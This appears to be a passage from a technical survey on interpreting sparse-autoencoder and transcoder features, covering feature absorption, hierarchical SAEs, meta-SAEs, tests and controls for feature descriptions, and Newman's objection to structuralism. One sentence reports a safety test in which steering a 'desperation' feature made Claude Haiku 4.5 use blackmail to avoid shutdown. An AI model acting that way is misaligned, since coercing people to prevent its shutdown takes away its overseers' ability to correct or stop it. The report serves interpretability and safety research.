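A parent feature can also remain but fail to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens beginning with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The model can still name the word's first letter, and ablation showed that it relies on the "short" feature to do so. After the researchers removed the part of that feature's decoder vector that points in the "starts with S" direction, ablating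 the feature had little effect. The "short" feature had taken on the general feature's role for this word, which the paper calls *feature absorption*.

The penalty on total feature strength causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ of length one, so its activation on "short" is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}$. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with the decoder vector $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q})/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the same activation at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

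This works only because "short" always begins with "s". In a toy experiment with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature fired only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

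Absorption lengthens the description of a feature by its connections. A later feature that depends on the first letter has to take input from the general feature, the "short" feature, and every other feature that has absorbed part of the general one. Its list of neighbors could then look like a random collection of words.

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce the problem by changing the training target. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. If the nested dictionaries contain the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 features, for instance, training minimizes

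$$\sum_{m\,\in\,\{100,\;1000,\;10000\}} \Big\|\,\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}-\sum_{i\le m} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2 .$$

One example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 features had a feature for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a feature for that name had taken over that case. If a Matryoshka SAE had the female-words feature among its first 100 features and the "Lily" feature further down, its smallest dictionary would have to reconstruct "Lily" without the "Lily" feature. The reconstruction error would then rise if the female-words feature did not fire on "Lily".

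Nested training substantially reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, measured an absorption score of 12.7 for a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 51.4 for an ordinary one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't ensure that the same general features reappear in another training run.

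### Finding parents by counting

Researchers usually identify parents by *activation coverage*, the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active. If the coverage exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 90%, the two features count as parent and child. Suppose that in a million tokens, a sport feature fires on 2,000, a tennis feature fires on 200, and both fire on 190. The sport feature covers 190 of the tennis feature's 200 activations, or 95%, so it counts as a parent of the tennis feature. The tennis feature covers only 190 of the sport feature's 2,000, or 9.5%, so it does not count as a parent of the sport feature.

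Coverage fails to reveal the parent feature when absorption is complete. The "starts with S" feature covers none of the activations on "short", even though the word starts with "s". An interpreter who suspects a missing parent can check whether the child's decoder vector includes part of the parent's direction, as it did for "short".

Coverage can also identify parents that make no sense. Cao and colleagues give examples from their *Tree SAE*, which assigns features to parents during training and lets a child fire only when its parent does. In one example, the meaningless feature that fires on 20% of tokens had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable features they considered as its children. The Tree SAE's firing rule may have produced some of these perfect scores, but spurious parents also appeared in other kinds of SAE.

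This case would look less convincing if coverage were compared with how often the parent fires overall. A parent that fires on 20% of tokens would cover about 20% of an unrelated feature's activations by chance, so perfect coverage is five times the chance level. The sport feature's 95% coverage is 475 times the 0.2% expected by chance.

The other example is harder to catch. A feature for time fires on words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Under the coverage rule, its children include a feature that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature is also weakly active on these words and the rule counts any activation above zero.

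Cao and colleagues therefore add a *reconstruction condition*. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}_c^{*}$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

$$\min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^{*}\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\;\; \mathbf{d}_c^{*}\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\big),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_c$ and $\mathbf{d}_p$ are the decoder vectors of child and parent. Taking the smaller of the two numbers means that both features have to help build the child's concept. If the child scores 0.6 and the parent 0.3, the pair gets 0.3. If the parent scores only 0.02, the pair gets 0.02 however well the child does. In their tests, a pair passes if both decoder vectors are among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe. The political feature failed because the time feature contributes almost nothing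 to the political concept.

Comparing the parent's and child's decoder vectors directly wouldn't work, though it would be simpler. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the vectors' average similarity was only 0.04 in a Tree SAE and 0.06 in an ordinary one. If the parent already supplies the general part of a concept, the child only has to add the rest, which can be nearly perpendicular to the general part.

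The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage either. For a feature that fires on "Monday", the time feature's decoder vector was only the third-best match to the probe. The second-best match was the decoder vector of a feature for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly". If we compared only directions, we would choose the prefix feature as the parent over the time feature. Coverage corrects this by requiring the parent to be general enough to include the child's cases.

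Cao and colleagues found many more pairs that met both conditions in Tree SAEs than in the other SAEs they tested. But some of the parents that the Tree SAE assigned failed the reconstruction condition, so an interpreter still has to check the families a Tree SAE provides.

### What a good hierarchy requires

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for relations between broad and narrow features, including coverage.

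| Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Each feature has an understandable meaning | One feature is for tennis, another for tennis rackets |
| The parent is more general than the child | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
| Children of one parent resemble each other | Rackets and serves both belong to tennis |
| The parent fires whenever the child does | Every racket image also activates "tennis" |
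| The parent usually fires at least as strongly as the child | Evidence for a tennis serve is also evidence for tennis |
| When the parent fires, at least one child usually does too | Most tennis images show a racket, a serve or some other aspect |
| The parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child | A clearer serve goes with stronger "tennis" activity |

The researchers applied these requirements to six types of SAE for models that process images. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, they built hierarchies from 500,000 images, using a version of the coverage rule with a 90% threshold, and evaluated them on another 500,000. To measure how general a feature is, they compared the images that activate it, assuming that a narrower feature fires on more similar images. They checked this measure on ImageNet, a set of images with a known hierarchy of categories, and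 it put 94% of the parent–child pairs in the right order.

Ordinary SAEs already contained usable families of features. About a third of the features fit into the hierarchy, and parents were usually more general than their children. Most of the hierarchies had few features below the second level. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE that nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes. It reconstructs each input first with a few active features, then with more. About a third of the features in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper, although parents and children differed little in generality below the second level. The matching-pursuit SAE, which tends to stop similar features from firing together, produced no hierarchy for CLIP.

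Many families failed the strength requirements. In every type of SAE, many parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this *soft absorption* because the parent weakens but still fires. The coverage threshold had already removed pairs in which the parent often did not fire, so soft absorption can affect families that otherwise look sound.

Soft absorption makes the coverage rule harder to fix. Ignoring the parent's weak activations would remove the political child from the time feature, but it would also remove some real parents if they too activate weakly when their children activate strongly. A parent's weak activation can also be reasonable. A picture of an egg may be strong evidence for "egg" and weaker evidence for "chicken", even if "egg" belongs under "chicken" in the hierarchy.

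Labeling a parent feature after its most common children can misdescribe what the family has in common. One parent in the CLIP hierarchy covers various kinds of birds, and also angels. The researchers suspect that wings and feathers explain this, so "winged things" might be a better label than "birds". Another parent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, and the word "pool" connects them.

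*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds a hierarchy of features into the SAE itself. Each general feature in the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) has its own small SAE for narrower features, which runs only when the general feature fires. The design follows evidence that a language model represents "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what makes a dog a corgi, much as a traditional definition gives a broader category and then what distinguishes the thing within it. In an H-SAE trained on Wikipedia text, a general feature for marriage had narrower features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

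When Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE on images, the levels carried little meaning. By their measure, almost none of the children were more specific than their parents, mainly because most of the children had no coherent subject. For example, a general feature for kitchens and living rooms had children with no clear connection to either. The design ensured that parents and children fired together, but not that they were related in meaning. This systematic test is stronger evidence than the marriage family, which its creators selected as an illustration, at least for images. H-SAEs may work better on text.

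### Features with several parents

A tree allows each feature only one parent, but many concepts belong under more than one. Shen and colleagues trained an SAE that chooses a whole set of parents for each feature, which can be empty. A set has to meet three conditions:

- All the parents are usually active when the child fires.
- Their combined contribution resembles the child's, and does so better than that of smaller or alternative sets.
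- The child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve without it.

The third condition excludes a child that merely duplicates its parents.

On text activations from Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 of about 30,700 active features received at least one parent, and 23.6% of those received more than one. One child with three parents fires on references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal to a higher court. Its parents respond to expressions about appeals courts, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to terms for the parties in a lawsuit. Each parent is much broader than the child, which is active on at most 38% of any one parent's activations. Together they identify it closely:

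- The child fired on 484 tokens, and all three parents were active on 442 of them, or 91%.
- All three parents fired together on 448 tokens, and the child was active on 442 of them, or 99%.

"The feature that fires when these three do" is nearly a complete description of when the child fires. It works like defining a bachelor as an unmarried man, where neither condition is enough alone. A tree allows only one parent per feature, so it would have to drop two of the three and would lose most of this precision. The parents' match to the child's contribution scored 0.55 with all three, 0.45 with the best two and 0.25 with the best one. The relation isn't a step in the model's computation, because all four features belong to the same layer's dictionary.

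The researchers chose this example because its vocabulary was easy to read, so it may be clearer than most. They also checked a sample of the relations in three ways. The relation had to predict activity on new text, the child had to add something beyond its parents, and a language model had to judge from the features' labels that the relation made sense. About 70% of the relations passed all three checks, compared with 41% when the same search was applied to an ordinary SAE after training and 19% for the Tree SAE's own assignments. Most of the new method's failures were on the third check. Over 90% of its relations passed each statistical check, but the language model rejected about a quarter of them. A relation can therefore be statistically reliable without giving an interpreter a sensible broader category for the feature.

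### Defining a feature by its parts

Larger dictionaries can combine features as well as split them. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Because training rewards using fewer features at a time, the larger dictionary may contain "blue square" but neither "blue" nor "square". Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in smaller ones.

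To recover the parts, they trained a *meta-SAE*, which takes the decoder vectors of another SAE as its input instead of the model's activations. Each feature then becomes a sum of a few parts. Theirs had 2,304 parts for a dictionary of 49,152 features, and used about four parts per feature on average. Some of the results read like definitions:

| Feature | Some of its parts |
| --- | --- |
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, German, famous people, astronomy, words with a capital E |
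| Rugby | Sports, leagues, Ireland, words beginning with R |
| Android | Operating systems, mobile phones, cities in California |

The parts combine to make up the feature. A parent has to be in the same dictionary as its child and fire when the child does, but a part can be missing from that dictionary. Meta-SAEs can therefore help when splitting or composition has removed the general feature. The parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE, so an interpreter may be able to look them up in a smaller dictionary.

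Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong candidates were random features, so the result is good evidence that the parts convey a feature's subject, but weak evidence that they separate similar features, such as those for Einstein and another German physicist.

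There are more than a trillion ways to choose 4 parts from 2,304, so a few parts can in principle make very fine distinctions, but similar features probably share many of their parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, and the missing 45% may include what distinguishes one feature from its closest relatives. The method also uses only decoder vectors, so it describes what a feature writes, not what makes it fire.

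### What a family adds to a description

If an unnamed feature's parent has a reliable label, that label indicates the feature's general kind. Knowing that a feature belongs under "time" rules out most of the dictionary, and an interpreter can search text about time for whatever activates it. Similarly, if an unnamed parent has children that fire on "Monday", "today" and "morning", their common subject suggests a name for the parent, although the angels and billiards example shows that the first guess may be wrong.

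Siblings help show what sets the feature apart. The most informative tokens are those on which the parent fires and the siblings don't. If a parent covers the days of the week and six children respond to Sunday through Friday, an unnamed seventh child is probably for Saturday. But this inference assumes that the children divide the parent's tokens without overlap, and features in a dictionary can overlap. In the GPT-2 cluster, for example, the second feature for "Tuesday" also fired on other days. The interpreter would therefore still have to test the seventh feature on "Saturday".

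Absorption can make the difference between sibling features misleading. Suppose an unlabeled feature fires on many female names but not on "Lily", because another feature has absorbed that name. An interpreter who doesn't know this might look for something that the other names share and "Lily" lacks, such as a particular origin or number of syllables. To avoid this mistake, the interpreter can check for a specific feature that fires on the exception and whose decoder vector includes part of the general feature's direction.

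In the dictionary that Shen and colleagues trained, about 65% of active features had neither parents nor children. These features may have parents or children that the method missed or that the dictionary doesn't contain, but an interpreter would have to describe them by their other connections.

A family also gives no information about meaning if none of its members has a name or a known connection to tokens. "This feature has one parent and fifteen siblings" describes only the family's shape. In the H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested, all 361 parents had exactly 16 children, so that description fits all 5,776 children. Adding how often each feature fires would narrow the choice but wouldn't reveal what any of them responds to. Identifying one member can be enough to provide a clue. If a sibling fires only on "divorce", the parent must cover that word, and an interpreter can start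 looking for the unnamed feature in text about marriage and family law.

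## Testing a description by what it predicts

An interpreter can test a relational description by using it to predict something they haven't looked at. In rough order of strength, they can predict when the feature fires, what changes when they ablate it, which of several similar features the description belongs to, and how the feature will affect the model on a new prompt. All these tests need controls, because a description can pass for reasons that have nothing to do with the feature's connections.

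### When the feature fires

In the usual test, a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the feature fires on each of $M$ new pieces of text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of correct predictions:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m].$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature fires on text $m$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction.

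The test is easy to pass if the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6 + 9 feature, the label "addition problems" would sort almost every text correctly, because random text seldom contains addition. To test the more precise relational description, the interpreter needs near misses such as 36 + 58.

The interpreter also has to predict from only the short list of neighbors in the description. Anyone who knows all of a transcoder feature's inputs and its threshold can calculate whether it fires, so a correct prediction from that information would show only that the arithmetic was right. Limiting the interpreter to ten or twenty neighbors tests whether they are enough to predict the firing.

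### What changes when the feature is ablated

A description that passes the firing test can still be wrong about the feature's effects. Ablation tests those effects, but a null result is hard to interpret. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior the researchers already knew it was tied to. Golimblevskaia and colleagues similarly found that transcoder descriptions from every method they tried scored low on *faithfulness*, which measures whether a feature pushes the output in the direction its description implies. They suspect other features have the same effect, so changing one makes little difference.

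Steering a feature more strongly can reveal an effect that weaker steering misses. In the acronym example of Ameisen and colleagues, reversing the sign of a lone "say _A" feature barely changed the output, but setting the feature to −5 times its normal strength did change it. *Many Are My Names* steers features in both directions and counts an effect only if it appears both with and without randomness in the model's word choice. Strong steering takes the model outside its normal range, though, so it gives better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

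If an interpreter can always blame redundant features when an ablation doesn't change the output, the description can never fail the test. In a fairer test, the interpreter names the redundant features in advance and predicts that ablating all of them together will change the output, while ablating a matched group of other features will not.

Some successful predictions are also uninformative. Suppose an attribution graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. With attention frozen, removing A lowers B's input by almost exactly the amount that the edge between them predicts. Ameisen and colleagues call such results "nearly forced". Predictions about C and the token are the real test, because A's effects on them pass through the original model's own MLP layers.

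To test the graphs, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. Across pairs of features, the graph's influence score and the measured change had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. A feature's influence through all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted that effect better than the feature's strength.

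A correlation of 0.72 is good support for using a graph to decide which neighbors matter, but weaker support for the details of a description. Some of the pairs have direct edges, where agreement is nearly forced. The calculation also used absolute values, so if the graph shows one feature exciting another, that would count as a success even if the first feature actually inhibited the second.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used features of whole conversation turns and checked whether the edges between them predicted the sign of the measured effect. The sign was right for nearly all of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, and for at least 95% of them in any one graph. The correlation between edge weights and measured effects fell as conversations got longer. The sign test left out weak edges, which may be less reliable.

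Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change to the original model and to the replacement model behind the graph, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error is in direction, since a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ whatever the sizes. The errors compound over further layers. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries.

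A description can therefore make fairly specific predictions about the next layer. For effects many layers later, it is safer to predict only which features or tokens will go up or down. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no standalone audits of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs comparable to those of SAEs, so these figures come mostly from the methods' developers.

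### Telling a feature from its look-alikes

A description can correctly predict a feature's firing and effects and still fit many other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined human-written labels for 722 features of two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 101 features were labeled "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features. Adding the feature's layer and component would help only partly, since the 101 "plural nouns" features came from 18 such combinations, an average of five or six features each.

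The firing test can't detect this problem. If two features fire on the same texts and have the same description, they get the same score. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* instead. For a feature $f$ and a similar feature $g$, the judge sees one text on which only $f$ fires and another on which only $g$ fires, and has to decide which better fits the description of $f$. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann didn't run this test, but comparing a feature with a similar one is a clear improvement on comparing it with random ones, which *SAEExplainer* (2026) still does when it tests descriptions of a feature's effects.

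The discrimination score works only if the two features fire on different texts. The two "green" features in Goel and colleagues' study show why features' effects on the model's output matter too. Both features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, are in similar middle layers and fire on the word "green", especially in code. The tokens they promote most are all related to green, and both fire on the same token of a prompt that asks for the color of grass in one word. But inhibiting Feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A did not change it.

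Goel and colleagues then used TWERA to list the later features that each one affects. Feature A connects to features for hex color codes, such as those that predict the next digits in "#6dbe5b". Feature B connects to features for naming colors in various languages and in code, including one that promotes saying "green". An interpreter who knew only these connections would correctly expect B to matter for the question about grass.

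In another example, three candidate features all seem related to blue in the tokens they promote, but only one changed the model's answer to "What is the color of a sapphire?" when inhibited. That feature's connections concern naming the color blue. Another connects to features for red, green and blue values in code, and the third seems to be a general color feature.

To find out whether connections help beyond a few chosen examples, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behavior on a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score is the *normalized rank* of the correct feature,

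$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

where $r$ is its rank among $n$ candidates. A score of 0 means that the judge always put it first, and 1 means always last.

A judge that guesses is equally likely to give the correct feature any rank from 1 to $n$, so the average rank is $(n+1)/2$ and the expected score is

$$\frac{\frac{n+1}{2}-1}{n-1}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

This result holds for groups of any size. The researchers also put the correct feature in each position of the list twice, so a judge that always kept the original order would also score 0.5.

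| What the judge saw for each feature | Normalized rank | Improvement on chance | Equivalent rank among four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top activating examples | 0.457 | 0.043 | 2.37 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 0.054 | 2.34 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 0.119 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 0.145 | 2.07 |

The standard descriptors are barely better than guessing, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose features that look alike on them. Adding downstream features to the examples nearly triples the improvement over chance. But the best result is equivalent to moving the correct feature from an average rank of 2.5 out of four to about 2.1, so the judge still often ranks a wrong feature first.

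Ten groups are also too few to estimate the size of the gain with confidence. For a group of four, a random normalized rank has a standard deviation of about 0.37. If the judge guessed but gave the same ranking whatever the order of the list, the average over ten groups would have a standard error of about $0.37/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.12. The best score is only 0.145 below chance, so luck could explain it. Repeating the ranking in different orders reduces the judge's noise but doesn't add features.

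Comparing two conditions on the same ten groups is more precise, because differences in difficulty between groups cancel out. But adding downstream features to the examples lowered the score by only 0.076, and a single group could account for all of that if its correct feature moved three quarters of the way from last place to first. Goel and colleagues report only averages, so it isn't clear how many groups improved. They also don't compare the judge with a ranking by each candidate's influence in the prompt's attribution graph, which would be a natural baseline.

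### What the feature does on a new prompt

In the "green" case, the researchers ran the strongest test after examining Feature A's connections. If A concerns hex codes, inhibiting it should affect the model's answer when it has to produce one. They asked the model, "What is the hex value of green?" and inhibited A. The answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

This is better evidence than the grass result because the researchers used the description to write a prompt where an apparently inactive mechanism would matter. The label "green" would not have led them to that prompt. The test would have been more convincing if they had also inhibited Feature B on the hex question. If inhibiting B changed that answer too, the two features would differ less than their connections suggest.

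Goel and colleagues report a similar case from a safety test in which a model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of several features related to "desperation" had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effects can vary with context, so predictions about new prompts should state when they apply. "Inhibiting A changes the answer" is true for the hex question but false for the grass question. "Inhibiting A changes the answer when the model is writing a color as a hex code" fits both results, and an interpreter can test it on red, purple or a color code inside a web page.

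### Shuffled neighbors

Giving a judge more text about colors might improve its ranking even if the text belonged to the wrong feature. To check, an interpreter can swap the neighbor lists of candidates in the same group. In the sapphire group, the feature for naming blue would get the list from the feature for red, green and blue values. A judge that uses the connections should now rank the correct feature lower. If the ranking stays the same, the connections did not cause the improvement.

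Lists from random features would be too easy for the judge to dismiss, because they would clearly have nothing to do with color. Biologists face the same problem when testing gene networks. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) uses a series of increasingly strict controls, including one that shuffles links only among pairs of genes with similar activity patterns and similar numbers of connections. The equivalent control for features would replace each neighbor with one that fires alongside the target about as often but has a much smaller virtual weight to it. Since TWERA combines co-activation with weight, this control would show whether the weights add anything beyond co-activation.

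Shuffling can also change more than the interpreter intends. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tested how models explain their own answers, the shuffled data formed a more connected graph than the real data. A test on features should therefore use real and shuffled lists that have the same length, come from the same layers and contain about the same amount of text.

Repeating the shuffle shows how often chance does as well as the real lists. If $k$ of $N$ shuffled versions score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

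$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+N}.$$

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses 999 rewired gene networks, which allow a p-value as low as 0.001. For the feature rankings, 19 shuffles would be enough for a p-value of 0.05 if none matched the real lists.

### Neighbors without their labels

The most important control removes the readable text from the neighbors. In the "green" example, Feature A's neighbors come with snippets of hex codes, which a judge could match to a question about hex codes without using the pattern of connections. The ranking test therefore supports describing a feature using neighbors that are already understood, but it doesn't show that a feature's relations are informative when the neighbors have no names, which is the case a relational description is supposed to handle.

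An interpreter could run the same ranking with three versions of each neighbor:

| Version | What the judge sees for each neighbor | What success would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | Text examples, promoted tokens and connection strength | Descriptions of the neighbors help |
| Anchored | An arbitrary number, connection strengths and paths to input and output tokens | Connections that lead to known tokens help |
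| Unlabeled | An arbitrary number and connection strengths only | The pattern of connections helps by itself |

The numbers should be consistent within a group, so the judge can tell when two candidates share a neighbor. They should also be new for each group and unrelated to the feature's real position in the dictionary, in case the judge has seen public labels for that feature. The candidates' own examples and promoted tokens should stay the same in every version, so any difference in score comes from the neighbors.

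The unlabeled version should score about the same as the standard descriptors, because "Candidate 1 excites features 812 and 95" gives the judge no reason to connect the candidate with grass. The anchored version may do better. If feature 812 promotes digits after a "#" and feature 95 promotes "green" at the start of an answer, the judge can work out which candidate matters for which question without a label for either feature.

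A fair version of the unlabeled test could also tell the judge which numbered features fire on the prompt and which of them feed the answer. The judge could then follow the connections from each candidate to the answer. That would test whether the connections predict the effect, but a simple calculation of influence might predict the effect as well as a language model does. If it did, the prediction would succeed without anyone having interpreted the features.

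### Random models and random dictionaries

A description can pass the firing test even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A judge read each feature's description and decided whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the feature fired. The results for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the random versions of the smaller models scored lower than the trained ones.

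Random weights preserve the identity of the input token, so an SAE can still find features that fire on one word and are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a different random vector every time it appeared, scores fell nearly to chance. The scores also didn't reflect a difference between trained and random models. In a trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few.

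*SAEBench* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a billion-parameter model. Descriptions of the trained model's features scored only slightly higher than descriptions of the random model's features. The trained model did much better on *sparse probing*, which tests whether a few features can detect a given concept. But the random model did better on a test of whether changing selected features affects one concept without affecting others. *SAEBench* warns that this kind of comparison can mislead, because concepts are harder to detect in a random model to begin with.

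Another control keeps the trained model but randomizes the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay close to random starting directions. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on predicting when features fire (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts such as the country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72).

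That result is less damaging than it sounds, because training could still change the decoder vectors substantially. They only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A vector at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to its start, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder vectors completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Random directions can evidently support some successful interventions, but fewer than learned directions do.

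None of these three studies tests descriptions made from connections, and Korznikov and colleagues did not run their controls on transcoders. An interpreter could train transcoders on a random model, list each feature's neighbors by TWERA and give the lists to the same judge. Some lists would probably look sensible, because a "Tuesday" feature in one layer could easily excite another "Tuesday" feature in a later layer when both depend on the same input token. A sensible-looking list for a single-word feature is therefore weak evidence of learned computation.

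Features that combine several inputs should provide a better comparison between trained and random networks. There is no reason to expect a random network to contain anything like the 6 + 9 feature, and it gives no sensible answer about grass that an intervention could change. The useful comparison is between trained and random features that respond to equally wide ranges of tokens, so that easy single-word features don't hide the difference.

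## Checking whether the description fits only one feature

A relational description can predict a feature's behavior well and still fit other features. In the worst case, it fits almost anything. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman argued that this happens whenever a description gives the pattern of some relations without identifying the relations. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. If Newman's argument also applied to descriptions of features, almost no such description could be false.

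### Newman's objection

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a set of objects together with a record of which objects stand in which relations. Three people of different heights, three books of different prices and three suitcases of different weights all have the same structure, because in each case a relation puts the three objects in order. The structure includes only the fact that some relation orders three things, not whether that relation is "taller than" or "heavier than".

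Newman pointed out that such a relation always exists. In set theory, a relation is any set of pairs, so the set of (spoon, river), (river, Tuesday) and (spoon, Tuesday) is a relation. It orders a spoon, a river and a Tuesday just as weight orders the suitcases.

Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), gives a short general proof. Suppose a structure has a set of objects $D$ and a relation $R$ among them, and let $X$ be any collection with at least as many members as $D$. Pair each object $d$ with a different member $\varphi(d)$ of $X$, and define a new relation on $X$:

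$$R^{\varphi} = \{(\varphi(d_1),\dots,\varphi(d_n)) : (d_1,\dots,d_n)\in R\}.$$

$R^{\varphi}$ holds among members of $X$ exactly when $R$ holds among their partners in $D$, so $X$ contains a copy of the structure. This requires only that $X$ be large enough. Saying that there are relations with this structure therefore adds nothing to a claim about how many things there are.

We must know more about the physical world than how many objects it contains. Newman's example was whether matter consists of atoms, which we need evidence to answer and not just a count of objects. Russell conceded the point in a letter reprinted in Demopoulos and Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He called his statements that we know only structure "either false or trivial" and added that he hadn't meant to say this. He had assumed that unperceived events can be next to our perceptions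 in space and time, and that we know this relation because we also perceive it.

Newman had an answer to the objection that he relies on artificial relations, which are just lists of pairs. Suppose the structure has four objects, one of which is linked to each of the other three, and we label that object $a$ and the others $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The relation "has a label from a different alphabet" then holds between exactly the linked pairs, and it is a rule rather than a list. The same method works for any structure.

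### Keeping the observation terms fixed

A Ramsey sentence usually keeps its observation terms, so Newman's original argument doesn't apply to it directly. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) calls it a confusion to think that the sentence states only a condition on how many things exist, but Demopoulos and Friedman argue that it states little more. If a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as the world contains the right number of unobservable things.

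Ketland found this almost correct and proved an exact version. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model (a mathematical structure in which it holds) that matches the observable world and has as many unobservable objects as the world does. The proof again pairs objects, this time the model's unobservable objects with the world's, and carries the theory's relations across. The correction matters because a theory can have only true observable consequences and still have no model that matches everything observable.

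Sometimes the observation terms completely determine what the theoretical terms apply to. *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) gives the example of a theory in which things are red exactly when they consist of "scarlatineal" particles and blue exactly when they consist of "azurean" ones. Once we know the colors of things, we know which particles they consist of. Most theories aren't like this. In physics, for example, two different particle collisions can produce the same detector readings.

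### Restricting the relations

One reply is that not every set of pairs should count as a relation. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) defends this idea against a similar argument by Hilary Putnam, which Lewis says Newman anticipated. According to Lewis, some classes are better suited than others to be what a word refers to, because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences. The class of silver things is better suited than the class of green things, and both are far better than a random assortment. If a theory's terms must refer to suitable classes, the theory can no longer come true easily.

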